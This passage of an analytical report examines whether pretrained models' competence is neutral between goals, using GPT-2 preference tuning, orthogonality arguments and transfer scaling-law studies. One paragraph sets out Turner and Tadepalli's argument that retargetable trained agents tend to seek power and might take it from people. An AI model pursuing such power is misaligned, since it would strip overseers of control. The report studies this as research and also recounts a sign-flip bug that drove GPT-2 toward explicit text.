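# What the cost of redirecting pretrained models shows about whether capability is neutral between goals

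## What a cheap change of objective could show

A pretrained model is a neural network that developers train on a large general dataset, usually by making it predict text, before they adapt it to a particular use. Adapting it often takes very little compared with the original training. A few lines of instruction, a few thousand examples or a short run of trial and error can turn a network that continues web pages into one that summarises news or solves algebra problems. Some people take this as a sign that the model's competence is neutral between goals, so that whoever supplies the goal also gets the competence. Others hold that the model had already learned the skill for the new task from its training data, and that the ease of adapting it shows only how much that data contained.

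In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI took GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it towards several different objectives. One version had to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way, and another had to continue them in a vividly descriptive way. For each objective, human raters picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and a second network learned to predict their picks. Its predictions became the score that the language model was trained to raise. Five thousand picks were enough for each objective. Raters preferred the redirected model to the original on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description, and using ten or twenty thousand picks brought no clear gain.

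Redirecting one starting model to two objectives with the same number of picks seems to support neutrality, but the results for summarisation make this less clear. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 picks for that task and got their best results only by collecting fresh ones as the model changed. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, and raters still slightly preferred a baseline that just prints the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the copying because the original model already did it occasionally, its copies were accurate, and raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. If they are right, training for the objective that used the most picks amplified something the model did before anyone redirected it.

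"Redirection cost" means the number of examples, parameters, bits or samples, or the amount of compute, that a developer needs to bring a pretrained model to a stated level of performance on a new objective. How much it differs between objectives depends on which of these is measured. In the GPT-2 experiment, the number of human picks varied twelvefold between objectives, while the number of training attempts was two million each time because the experimenters fixed it in advance.

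### Orthogonality, at design time and at run time

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that competence might be neutral between goals. The thesis is that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. It is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist and doesn't cover how hard they would be to produce.

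Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong claim also concerns difficulty, and holds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines that aliens offer a fortune for every paperclip. People would see well enough how to make paperclips for pay, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. Some goals fail the test because of what they require. No payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong claim therefore allows some goals to be harder to pursue than others, but it rules out any extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

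In the comments beneath the original of that entry, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the standard were only 50% efficiency. He also expected that if orthogonality failed anywhere, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips. They disagreed widely about how much evidence there was, and neither had a measurement to support his view.

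Yudkowsky's thesis, in either form, is about the whole space of designs. He gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only pursue functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily give it the goal of increasing the number of diamonds in the world, but he does not count this against orthogonality, since some other design could have that goal. Orthogonality at design time means that for any goal, someone could build a system that pursues it. Orthogonality at run time means that a single system can switch from one goal to another after its builders have finished. Homing pigeons have only the design-time kind, since a breeder can raise one for a loft almost anywhere, but nobody can redirect a grown pigeon to a new loft. A satellite navigator has the run-time kind, since its user can enter any address on its map.

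How hard it is to redirect a pretrained model bears on the run-time property, which is whether an existing system's competence can serve another goal. It tells us little about design time, because an easy redirection only adds one more example of a system with a certain goal, and a difficult one leaves open that a different design would have done better. Retraining alters the network and so, strictly, makes a new system, but the new system inherits its competence from the old one, so the run-time question still applies. The argument that a system must give something up to keep every goal open comes up later, with agents trained to accept any reward.

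### Retargetability

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines something close to a redirection cost in physical terms. An optimizing system, in his definition, tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. It is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers will send the vase to another spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable. A tree is an intermediate case, since it grows robustly towards its mature form, but changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

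The tree is perhaps the most useful of these for thinking about neural networks. A pretrained model might keep its objective in something like a register, so that a short text or a small change to the parameters is enough to replace it. Or the objective might run through the whole network, as the genome runs through the tree. The GPT-2 experiment can't settle this, because the experimenters didn't look for the smallest change that would work. Flint's definition also requires that the system still be good at reaching its target after the change, so a change that wrecks the robot's steering doesn't count as retargeting it.

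*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains why the ease of redirecting a decision procedure matters for AI risk. Suppose that Pac-Man can end in one of three ways: killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Take a goal that scores death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the score for death with the score for either fruit gives a goal for which staying alive is best. Every goal that favours death has two such variants, so most goals favour survival. The theorem generalises this example. Suppose that whenever a setting of a procedure's parameters makes it choose outcomes of kind A, n distinct rearrangements of that setting would make it choose kind B. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. The procedure need not be close to optimal.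 Since an agent that stays alive and gathers resources can reach many more outcomes than one that doesn't, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable procedures tend to seek power. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and that sufficiently capable trained agents would therefore tend to take power from people, but they say that the theorem does not prove this.

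Their retargetability belongs to the training process, which takes in a reward and produces an agent. The definition requires that a suitable rearrangement exist but doesn't limit how much training under it may take. That amount matters when the process includes a pretrained model. If the model's competence serves any goal equally well, counting over all rearranged goals is a fair way to think about what developers might end up with. If the competence can be redirected with little training only to goals close to the pretraining data, a modest amount of further training would never reach many of the goals in the count. The theorem would still hold, but much of its relevance to such systems would depend on which goals that training could reach.

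### How developers redirect a model

Pretraining on text works by prediction. The developer cuts a huge collection of documents (web pages, for GPT-2) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each token given the ones before it. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, so the model defines a distribution over texts. Running the model means drawing from that distribution.

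The easiest way to redirect such a model leaves its parameters unchanged. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input, such as three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence. The most likely continuation is then a translation. Sometimes even the examples are unnecessary. Ziegler and colleagues got the original GPT-2 to summarise a post by adding "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, after it. But when the researchers checked 30 of these summaries for each of their two datasets, only 6 in each set were accurate, compared with 26 and 29 for the model trained on 60,000 picks. An estimate of the effort needed to redirect a model is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how well the redirected model performs.

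Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the new task, typically inputs paired with good outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the network. With an adapter, the developer freezes the original network, adds a small set of new parameters, and trains only those. One common design adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, which can keep the number of trainable parameters below one per cent of the total. A developer who uses an adapter can therefore measure what it took to redirect the model as a count of parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't give a useful count, because it adjusts all of them.

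In reinforcement learning, the network learns from its own attempts rather than from example answers. Each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the GPT-2 experiment, the score came from the network that had learned to predict the raters' picks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that can check the result, such as by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or running code against tests. This method fails if the model never produces an attempt that passes the check, because training then has no successful attempts to make more likely.

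### Two readings of a low price

In this report, a competence is target-neutral if someone can direct it at any objective with no effort beyond stating the objective and doing the work it requires. Target-neutrality is the strong form of orthogonality applied to a single trained model. The reuse reading is the view that redirection takes little effort because the model had already learned the skill needed for the new objective from its pretraining data.

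Both readings are reasonable. Text comes from people with incompatible aims, such as prosecutors and defence lawyers. A network that predicts all of it has to model how each aim shapes what its holder writes, and it cannot do this while tied to one aim of its own. This is a reason to expect some neutrality from pretraining in particular. The same fact also supports the reuse reading, because these aims are the ones that people have and write about. An intermediate position is that a pretrained model is neutral only between the goals that its data makes plausible.

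The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't decide between them either. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and with such a penalty one can write down the best possible result. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a text y, r(y) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best redirected model has

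π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The formula is neutral in the sense that it accepts any score and doesn't favour happy texts over gloomy ones. But the redirected model only reweights the original distribution, ρ, so the drift it needs depends on what ρ contained. Suppose the aim is to make the model produce only texts of a certain kind, to which ρ gave total probability p. The smallest drift that achieves this is ln(1/p) nats. The GPT-2 experiments used drift targets of about 10 nats for the happy objective and 6 for the descriptive one, which were not measurements of the minimum drift needed. Ten nats would be enough to turn a kind of continuation that the original model wrote once in some 22,000 tries into the only kind it writes, and six nats would do the same for one try in about 400. A behaviour that the model would show once in 10⁵⁰ tries would need about 115 nats, and trial and error would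 in practice never find it. Whether capability is neutral between goals therefore depends on whether ρ spreads its probability widely over possible goals or concentrates it on familiar ones, which is in dispute. Stating the objective in a good prompt complicates matters further, because it changes ρ before any training starts.

An accident during the same project illustrates the ambiguity. OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes a bug that reversed the signs of both the score and the penalty, which left the model fluent but training towards the opposite of what the raters wanted. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so after a night of training the model wrote only those. The reversal required no new data and no more training than the intended objective would have had. A believer in target-neutrality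 would expect this result, but so would a defender of reuse, because gloomy and explicit prose is common in text that people write. Nobody planned the run as a measurement, so there is no comparison that could tell the two explanations apart.

The same goes for almost any single case in which a model needs little further training to pursue a new objective. Five thousand human choices could be enough to teach a model to write happy continuations if its competence served all goals equally, or if it had already read a great many happy stories. Ziegler and colleagues lean towards the second explanation when they wonder why the style tasks needed so little data. They point to earlier work in which text-predicting models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing how much training different objectives need, and choosing objectives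 for which the explanations lead to different predictions.

The obvious variable to test is the new objective's distance from the pretraining data. On the reuse reading, redirection should take more training as the new objective relies on skills that the data exercised less, until it takes as much as learning from scratch. Under target-neutrality, distance has no effect of its own, so if two objectives are equally hard and equally easy to state, the one that nobody ever wrote about should take no more training than the familiar one. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining data of most large models.

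A sharper comparison keeps the task and changes only its direction. For example, a researcher could ask a model to label cheerful film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". The model must still tell the two kinds apart, and the instruction is barely longer. The swap should be easy if the model's competence is target-neutral, but hard if that competence consists of reused habits, because nearly all the training text uses those words the other way round. Replacing the usual labels with meaningless ones makes a similar test. The reversed objective must be one that people rarely pursue, and the OpenAI accident is weaker evidence because it doesn't meet this condition.

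The most general test takes the resources needed to redirect a model and subtracts those needed to state the objective and to do the work it demands. Target-neutrality is the claim that the remainder is zero for every objective, or, in Yudkowsky's looser version, within a few per cent of zero. On the reuse reading, the remainder is small for familiar objectives and large for strange ones.

Both subtractions are necessary. Teaching any model 1,000 random yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits, so if an arbitrary objective needs a lot of training, that may show only that it takes long to state. Objectives that take equally long to state can differ just as much in how hard they are to learn. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. Any reasonable training method learns to stand still if the reward is at the starting position, but most methods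 of the time failed altogether when it was at the end of the game, even though that objective takes no more words to state.

For GPT-2, there is too little data to take the subtraction far. Choosing one continuation from four conveys at most two bits, so the raters conveyed at most 10,000 bits about the happy objective and at most 120,000 about summarisation. Much of that was noise, since the researchers agreed with their hired raters on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of those for Reddit summaries, where chance would give 25%. The experiment cannot show how much of the twelvefold difference arose because summarisation was harder to convey, how much because it was harder to do, and how much because redirecting the model to it took extra data beyond what those two difficulties explain.

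The weak point of the procedure is the phrase "the work it demands". If all unexpected extra training is attributed to the objective's difficulty, no result can count against target-neutrality. Difficulty therefore needs a measure that doesn't involve the pretrained model, and the natural one is how much training a network of the same kind needs to learn the same objective from scratch. Reversed objectives avoid the problem because both directions are equally hard for an untrained network, so any difference between them for the pretrained model must come from its pretraining.

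The reuse reading can be stretched in the same way. When a model can be redirected with little training, one can always say that it had already learned "reasoning" or "following instructions", and for a large model that will nearly always be true. But a skill of following any instruction, learned from data and reused for every new objective, would be hard to distinguish from target-neutrality. The two views conflict only if the reused skill is narrower, like writing happy prose or copying accurate sentences.

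## Language models retrained to write Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with untrained networks that the GPT-2 experiment lacked. They measured how much data networks with and without pretraining need to predict Python code. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in three ways. Some networks started with random parameters and learned from Python alone, which researchers call training from scratch. Others first learned to predict ordinary text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, then trained on Python. The rest first learned from an equal mix of such text and code in other programming languages, including C, Java and JavaScript, then trained on Python.

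The researchers varied both the size of the network and the amount of Python by a factor of about ten thousand. They trained each network until it stopped improving and scored it on Python it had not seen. The score was the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss.

### Effective data transferred

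Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A network of the same size trained from scratch will usually need more Python to reach that loss. The number of extra characters, D_T, is the effective data transferred, or how much Python the pretraining saved. This measure leaves out the resources used for pretraining, which is reasonable when the question is what an existing competence is good for.

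Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple equation, a scaling law for transfer, fitted their results as long as Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. The last two columns below apply the equation to a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python.

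| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T in the example | D_T ÷ D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.4 × 10⁸ characters | about 470 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 5.5 × 10⁸ characters | about 1,800 |

For the model pretrained on text, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, and multiplying both by 19,000 gives roughly 140 million characters. That is about 470 times the 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case to illustrate their definition, but they read a ratio of about 1,000 directly off the measured curves. The fitted equation is therefore off by a factor of about two in this case, so its outputs are accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

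Even so, the pretrained model needed only about 0.2% of the Python that an untrained one would have needed. Both readings predict a large reduction, so the difference between the two kinds of pretraining is more informative. Other programming languages share loops, functions, brackets and indentation with Python, so on the reuse reading, pretraining on them should be worth much more than pretraining on prose. It was worth only about four times as much in this example, and the equation gives a factor of about seven when the model has just 300 characters of Python to train on. Hernandez and colleagues had guessed that the factor would be more than ten, and the result surprised them a little.

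Pretraining on ordinary prose already gave most of the benefit, which a believer in target-neutrality can cite as evidence. But Python files contain a good deal of English in comments, documentation and function names, as Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment can't show how much of the 140 million characters came from recognising English words and how much from something more abstract.

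### What the exponents measure

The exponent α describes how D_T, the amount of Python data that pretraining replaces, changes as the amount of fine-tuning data, D_F, grows. For the model pretrained on text, increasing D_F tenfold raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. If α were zero, pretraining would replace the same amount of Python data regardless of D_F. Hernandez and colleagues take α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with smaller values for closer pairs. They call this proximity "directed" because text might prepare a model for Python better than Python prepares it for text.

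The exponent β describes how transfer grows with model size. For a network with ten times the parameters, pretraining replaces 2.4 times as much Python data. Because β was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining data, Hernandez and colleagues concluded that it seems to depend only on the architecture and the target. They suggest that it measures how well the architecture generalises on Python. This is perhaps the paper's most promising result for target-neutrality. If transfer to a new objective grows with model size at the same rate whatever the pretraining data, part of larger models' competence might be general.

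But the agreement between the two values of β is weaker than it looks. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each amount of Python and noticed that the exponents were roughly the same. They then fixed β at 0.38 for all the curves and fitted the remaining constants, and they used a similar procedure for the other kind of pretraining. They give no error bars for β. The match therefore means that one value fitted both sets of runs tolerably well, and half of the mixed pretraining data was text anyway. Even if β were exactly equal, the amount carried over would still depend on the pretraining data, because k was eleven times larger with code in the mix.

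Later experiments that changed the pretraining data more drastically found that scaling exponents can change. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in accelerators. They measured the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget. It was 0.517 for models trained from scratch and 0.526 after pretraining on ordinary jets. It fell to 0.224 after pretraining on the same number of jets when the mix included some whose branching structure resembled that of the target classes. This mix was also more varied, so Uslu and colleagues caution that they can't say whether variety or resemblance lowered the exponent.

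In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 publicly available language models whose pretraining mixtures are documented. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the exponent for the benefit of extra pretraining data was 0.45 with a full mixture and 0.18 with the code removed. Mathematical text was associated with an even larger improvement in that exponent than code was, while books and encyclopedias were associated with slower progress on programming. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that these are associations among models trained by others, and that the mixtures vary in only a few ways. To check the estimates, they trained models on the mixtures predicted to be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted.

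Neither of these exponents is β, so neither result contradicts the β of 0.38. Exponents also don't have to stay fixed in theory. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) identifies conditions in a simple linear model under which transfer gives a better exponent than either dataset would alone. The shared β is best treated as a rough regularity across two overlapping mixtures, and it provides little support for a general component.

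### Python already in the text

Web pages contain code, so the text-only models might have seen some Python. Before fine-tuning, the larger ones predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text contained that much Python, this could explain the result without any transfer from English. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues added 0.3% Python to the pretraining data. If the models had been benefiting only from the Python in the text, the amount of Python their performance was equivalent to should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

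That conclusion probably stands, but the check doesn't rule out an important role for traces of Python. Suppose each character of Python mixed into text is worth m characters of Python on its own. The added 0.3% raised the effective amount by 3.5 times 0.3%, so m would be 3.5, and text with about 0.09% Python in it would explain the original result. More than two thirds of the effective data would still be due to the text. But the text would have helped by making a small amount of Python more effective, not by teaching a model to predict a language absent from its training data.

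### More targets than Python

Python was the only target, so we can't tell whether the equation describes transfer in general or something particular to Python. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of effective data to human languages, using 774 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In its scaling law, a token of the target language counts as one token, a token of another language counts as a fraction τ of one, and repeated data is discounted. On language mixtures not used to fit the law, a version with one τ for all other languages explained 66% of the variation in results. Giving separate values of τ to the three languages that most often accompanied the target raised this to 82%. The results therefore depend on which other languages a model was trained on, as well as how much of them.

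Longpre and colleagues also scored pairs of languages by how much training on one helps with the other, on a scale where zero means no transfer. The mean was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. They suspect that shared spelling and word pieces are a main source of transfer, more so than deeper similarities of grammar. If so, much of the saving comes from a very narrow kind of reuse. But the scores don't measure redirection directly, because the models learned both languages at once and had to divide their capacity between them. The researchers measured only 80 of the pairs and estimated the others.

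*Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a second programming language helps when data in the first is already plentiful. It compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one language with training once on those tokens and 64 billion tokens of another. For Python, adding most of the other languages helped slightly less than repeating the Python data. But adding Python helped with the other six languages, and Java gained greatly from C#, which it closely resembles. The asymmetry between Python and the other languages fits the idea that proximity depends on direction. The results also suggest that the enormous savings in the OpenAI experiment depended on Python data being scarce.

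### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much of the need for fine-tuning data would remain if pretraining could go on for ever. He fitted an equation that earlier work on images had proposed:

L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on the target, p the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. α and β are again fitted exponents, but they aren't the quantities that Hernandez and colleagues measured. As p grows, the term with A vanishes and leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Pretraining can't remove G, but more fine-tuning data shrinks its contribution, since f^−β multiplies it. E is the loss that neither kind of training can remove, because the target is partly unpredictable.

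Barnett took a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at 15 stages of its pretraining, and fine-tuned each version on very small samples from five datasets. G was 2.57 for an encyclopedia of people in an invented universe, 1.31 for a statistics textbook, 0.60 for emails from the energy company Enron, 0.55 for the genome of a cat and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. If p counts training steps, the pretraining term for the invented encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05 by the last stage, so according to the fit, more pretraining of the same kind would hardly have made the encyclopedia easier to learn.

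The values of G don't fit the distance between the pretraining data and the target well. The pretraining data included the Enron emails and almost certainly did not include the mathematics papers, yet the emails have the larger gap. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome but found a small one, which he explains by its high E, since a sequence with little structure leaves little to gain from any training. The large gap for the encyclopedia isn't good evidence against target-neutrality either, since nobody could know its invented facts without being told.

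The exponent on pretraining varied much less between datasets than G did, ranging from 0.61 to 0.76. Barnett takes this as a sign that pretraining contributes consistently whatever the target. Like the shared β, the exponent resembles a general component, but all five values come from the same model at the same 15 stages, so they may reflect only how that one training run progressed.

Barnett's equation also can't supply the comparison with an untrained network. With no training of either kind, the version fitted to the encyclopedia gives a loss of about 288, whereas a network that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would score 10.8. Estimates of what pretraining leaves undone also depend partly on which equation the researcher picks. Barnett's implies that pretraining effectively multiplies fine-tuning data by a constant factor, while Hernandez and colleagues found a factor that falls steeply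 as fine-tuning data grows. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted image classifiers with an equation that adds a separate term for each kind of data. In their equation, extra fine-tuning data doesn't reduce the loss due to insufficient pretraining.

### Ossification

Pretraining made small models worse when Python data was plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a network of each size needs to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pretrained models didn't match networks trained from scratch. Million-parameter models trained from scratch did better than pretrained ones once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The researchers called this ossification because they pictured pretraining as setting the parameters in a shape that later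 training can't fully undo.

Redirecting these small models took more training than teaching them the objective from scratch, which could not happen if strict target-neutrality held. However, Hernandez and colleagues did little to adjust their training settings for fine-tuning. They acknowledge that better settings might have prevented this result in the small models, and that large models might behave differently.

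Some larger models show a similar pattern. Using models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues compared training from scratch in one language with fine-tuning a model that had already learned many languages. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first in all eight languages they plotted, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why. Few people who redirect a model have that much data, so the crossover matters more for the theory than for ordinary fine-tuning.

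Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested how the problem develops as pretraining continues. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly it learned. The two smallest models learned Vietnamese more slowly from the second cycle on, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. They compared each model with itself after one cycle, so the results show that pretraining can go on too long, but they don't show that these models would have learned Vietnamese better from scratch.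 *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports a related decline after ordinary fine-tuning.

The timing of the new data also matters. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models trained on specialised data only during fine-tuning with models that also had some of it mixed into pretraining. Fine-tuning alone requires a larger model to reach the same performance in the specialised field. If capability could be redirected to any field without extra resources, developers would have less reason to choose the field early.

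### A change of data, with the objective kept

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured transfer to one target with one type of network, using training settings chosen for ordinary text. They did no reinforcement learning and no training on labelled tasks. They argue that English and Python differ enough to be informative about transfer between distant kinds of data, but they don't know whether other pairs would follow the same equation.

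The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about goals, because every network had the same objective throughout, predicting the next token. Only the source of the tokens changed. The saving of 140 million characters shows that much of what a model learns from prose helps it predict code. The experiment did not test whether the same competence would serve an objective that conflicts with prediction or rewards outcomes in the world.

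A small change to the experiment, which Hernandez and colleagues didn't make, would at least separate the effect of general structure from that of familiar words. A researcher could use a fixed secret code to replace every token of the Python data with another. An untrained network would find the coded Python exactly as hard as the original, because it has learned nothing about either. Specifying the code for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 700,000 bits, or less than 100 kilobytes, which is small compared with the 140 million characters saved. If most of the saving remained, the model would have transferred something more abstract than English words and familiar symbols. If the saving disappeared, that would be strong evidence for the reuse reading.

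## Similarity between tasks, and when pretraining hurts

Hernandez and colleagues changed the data and kept the objective the same. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) trained all their networks on the same images and varied only the task. Their experiment can therefore test whether a network is easier to move between similar tasks, as the reuse reading predicts and target-neutrality rules out.

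### Twenty-six tasks on the same pictures

Zamir and colleagues built a collection of 4 million pictures of rooms in about 600 buildings, each labelled with answers for 26 tasks. Some tasks, such as finding edges, need little more than comparing neighbouring pixels. Others include estimating how far away each point is, working out which way each surface faces, and naming the kind of room. For each task, the researchers trained a network with an encoder, which turned the picture into an internal numerical description, and a decoder, which turned that description into an answer.

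To measure transfer, they froze the encoder from one task and trained a small new network to solve another task from the encoder's description of a picture. The new network was shallow and learned from 16,000 pictures, compared with 120,000 for the original networks. They set these limits because a picture already contains the information for all the tasks, so a large enough network could extract it without any encoder. A shallow network with little data can succeed only if the encoder has put the information into a form that is easy to use. Four of the tasks, including colouring in grey pictures, served only as sources, which left 22 targets with 25 possible sources each. Including those that combined several encoders, they trained about 3,000 of these small networks, using nearly 48,000 hours of processor time.

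Errors in estimating distance and in naming a room are measured on different scales, so Zamir and colleagues compared sources only within each target. For every pair of sources, they calculated the share of test pictures on which one led to a better answer, then combined these win rates into a score for each source. This makes the targets comparable but ignores the size of the differences, so a source that is slightly better on nearly every picture scores as high as one that is much better on them.

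When the researchers grouped the tasks by which targets each one helped, they got roughly the groups a person would have guessed: tasks about three-dimensional shape, flat patterns, the overall geometry of the scene, and meaning. Transfer worked better from surface direction to distance than the reverse, even though the direction a surface faces follows from how distance changes across it. The grouping hardly changed when the researchers used other architectures or varied the amount of data for the small networks sixteenfold. They also used the scores to plan which tasks to train in full and which to obtain by transfer. For one set of ten tasks, this cut the number of labelled examples by about two thirds with nearly the same performance. The plans also did far better than random ones.

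To see what this says about neutrality, it helps to split the performance of a source network s on a target task t into parts:

P(s, t) = e(t) + q(s) + m(s, t)

Here e(t) is how easy the target is for any network, q(s) is how useful the source network is for targets in general, and m(s, t) is how well this source suits this target in particular. Target-neutrality allows tasks to differ in e and networks to differ in q, but it requires m to be zero. The reuse reading predicts a large m wherever two tasks share skills.

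Comparing sources within a target removes e(t). The plans could still beat random ones partly because of q, since a source that is good for everything beats a random source on every target. But if networks differed only in q, every target would rank the sources the same way, and there would be no groups. The groups are therefore good evidence that m is not zero for these networks.

These results may not extend to language models. Each of these encoders had learned a single task, and training a network only to find edges doesn't require it to keep information about what a room is for. Few people would claim that such a network's capability is neutral between goals. Predicting text is a much broader task, and it may produce representations that are useful for nearly any other task. Zamir and colleagues also kept the encoders frozen in these comparisons, so they measured how accessible the information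 was. Ordinary fine-tuning might have narrowed the differences.

### Task2Vec

Developers choosing a pretrained model can't train thousands of networks first. A transferability estimate is a score, computed without full fine-tuning, that predicts how well a pretrained model will do on a new task. Several of these scores are meant to measure m(s, t) directly, so their successes and failures are evidence about what makes a model easy to redirect.

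Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, describe each task by the parts of a network that it depends on. They start with one fixed network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They train a new output layer for the task and leave the rest of the network alone. Then they measure how strongly the network's predictions would respond to a small change in each of the other parameters. For a parameter wᵢ, this is the Fisher information:

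Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²]

p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for picture x, and the average runs over the task's pictures and the network's own predicted labels. If Fᵢ is near zero, the task makes no use of that parameter. Averaging the values within each filter, a group of parameters that responds to one visual pattern, gives a list of numbers called the task's embedding.

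Two tasks that rely on the same filters have Task2Vec embeddings that point in similar directions. Tasks with larger embeddings tended to have higher error rates, so an embedding's direction and size give separate, rough measures of what a task needs and how hard it is. Task2Vec's distances between species-identification tasks agreed well with the biological family tree, and it placed the clothing tasks "jeans", "denim" and "ripped" close together.

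Achille and colleagues then used the embeddings to choose among networks that each specialised in one task or a few related ones. The table gives the error rate for the best possible choice, and the average increase over that rate for methods of choosing that need less computation.

| How the network was chosen | Species tasks | Species and clothing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice, found by trying all | 31.2% error | 22.9% error |
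| At random | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30% | +76% |
| The specialist with the most similar task | +43% | +40% |
| Similarity, adjusted for the complexity of the specialist's task | +10% | +29% |

For the species tasks, picking the most similar specialist did worse than always using the general network. Achille and colleagues suggest that a specialist trained on a very similar task may have learned too little because that task was too simple. Their adjustment, which favours specialists trained on complex tasks, removed most of the excess error. Most specialists were no better than the general network, but a few were much better.

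This gives some support to target-neutrality, since breadth of training, which belongs to q, sometimes mattered more than similarity between tasks. But choosing a specialist by similarity alone easily outperformed using the general network once the tasks included both animals and clothes. All the specialists had also started from ImageNet training, so they shared much of their general competence before they specialized.

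### LEEP, with an example

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, use only a classifier's outputs. Suppose a network sorts pictures into some old classes z, and a developer has n pictures xᵢ with new labels yᵢ. The network still gives each picture a probability θ(xᵢ)_z for every old class, even if none of the classes fits. The first step is to measure how the new labels go together with the old classes:

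P̂(y|z) = (sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over pictures with label y) ÷ (sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over all pictures)

One can then predict a new label by way of the old classes. LEEP, which stands for "log expected empirical prediction", is the average log probability that this method gives to the correct label:

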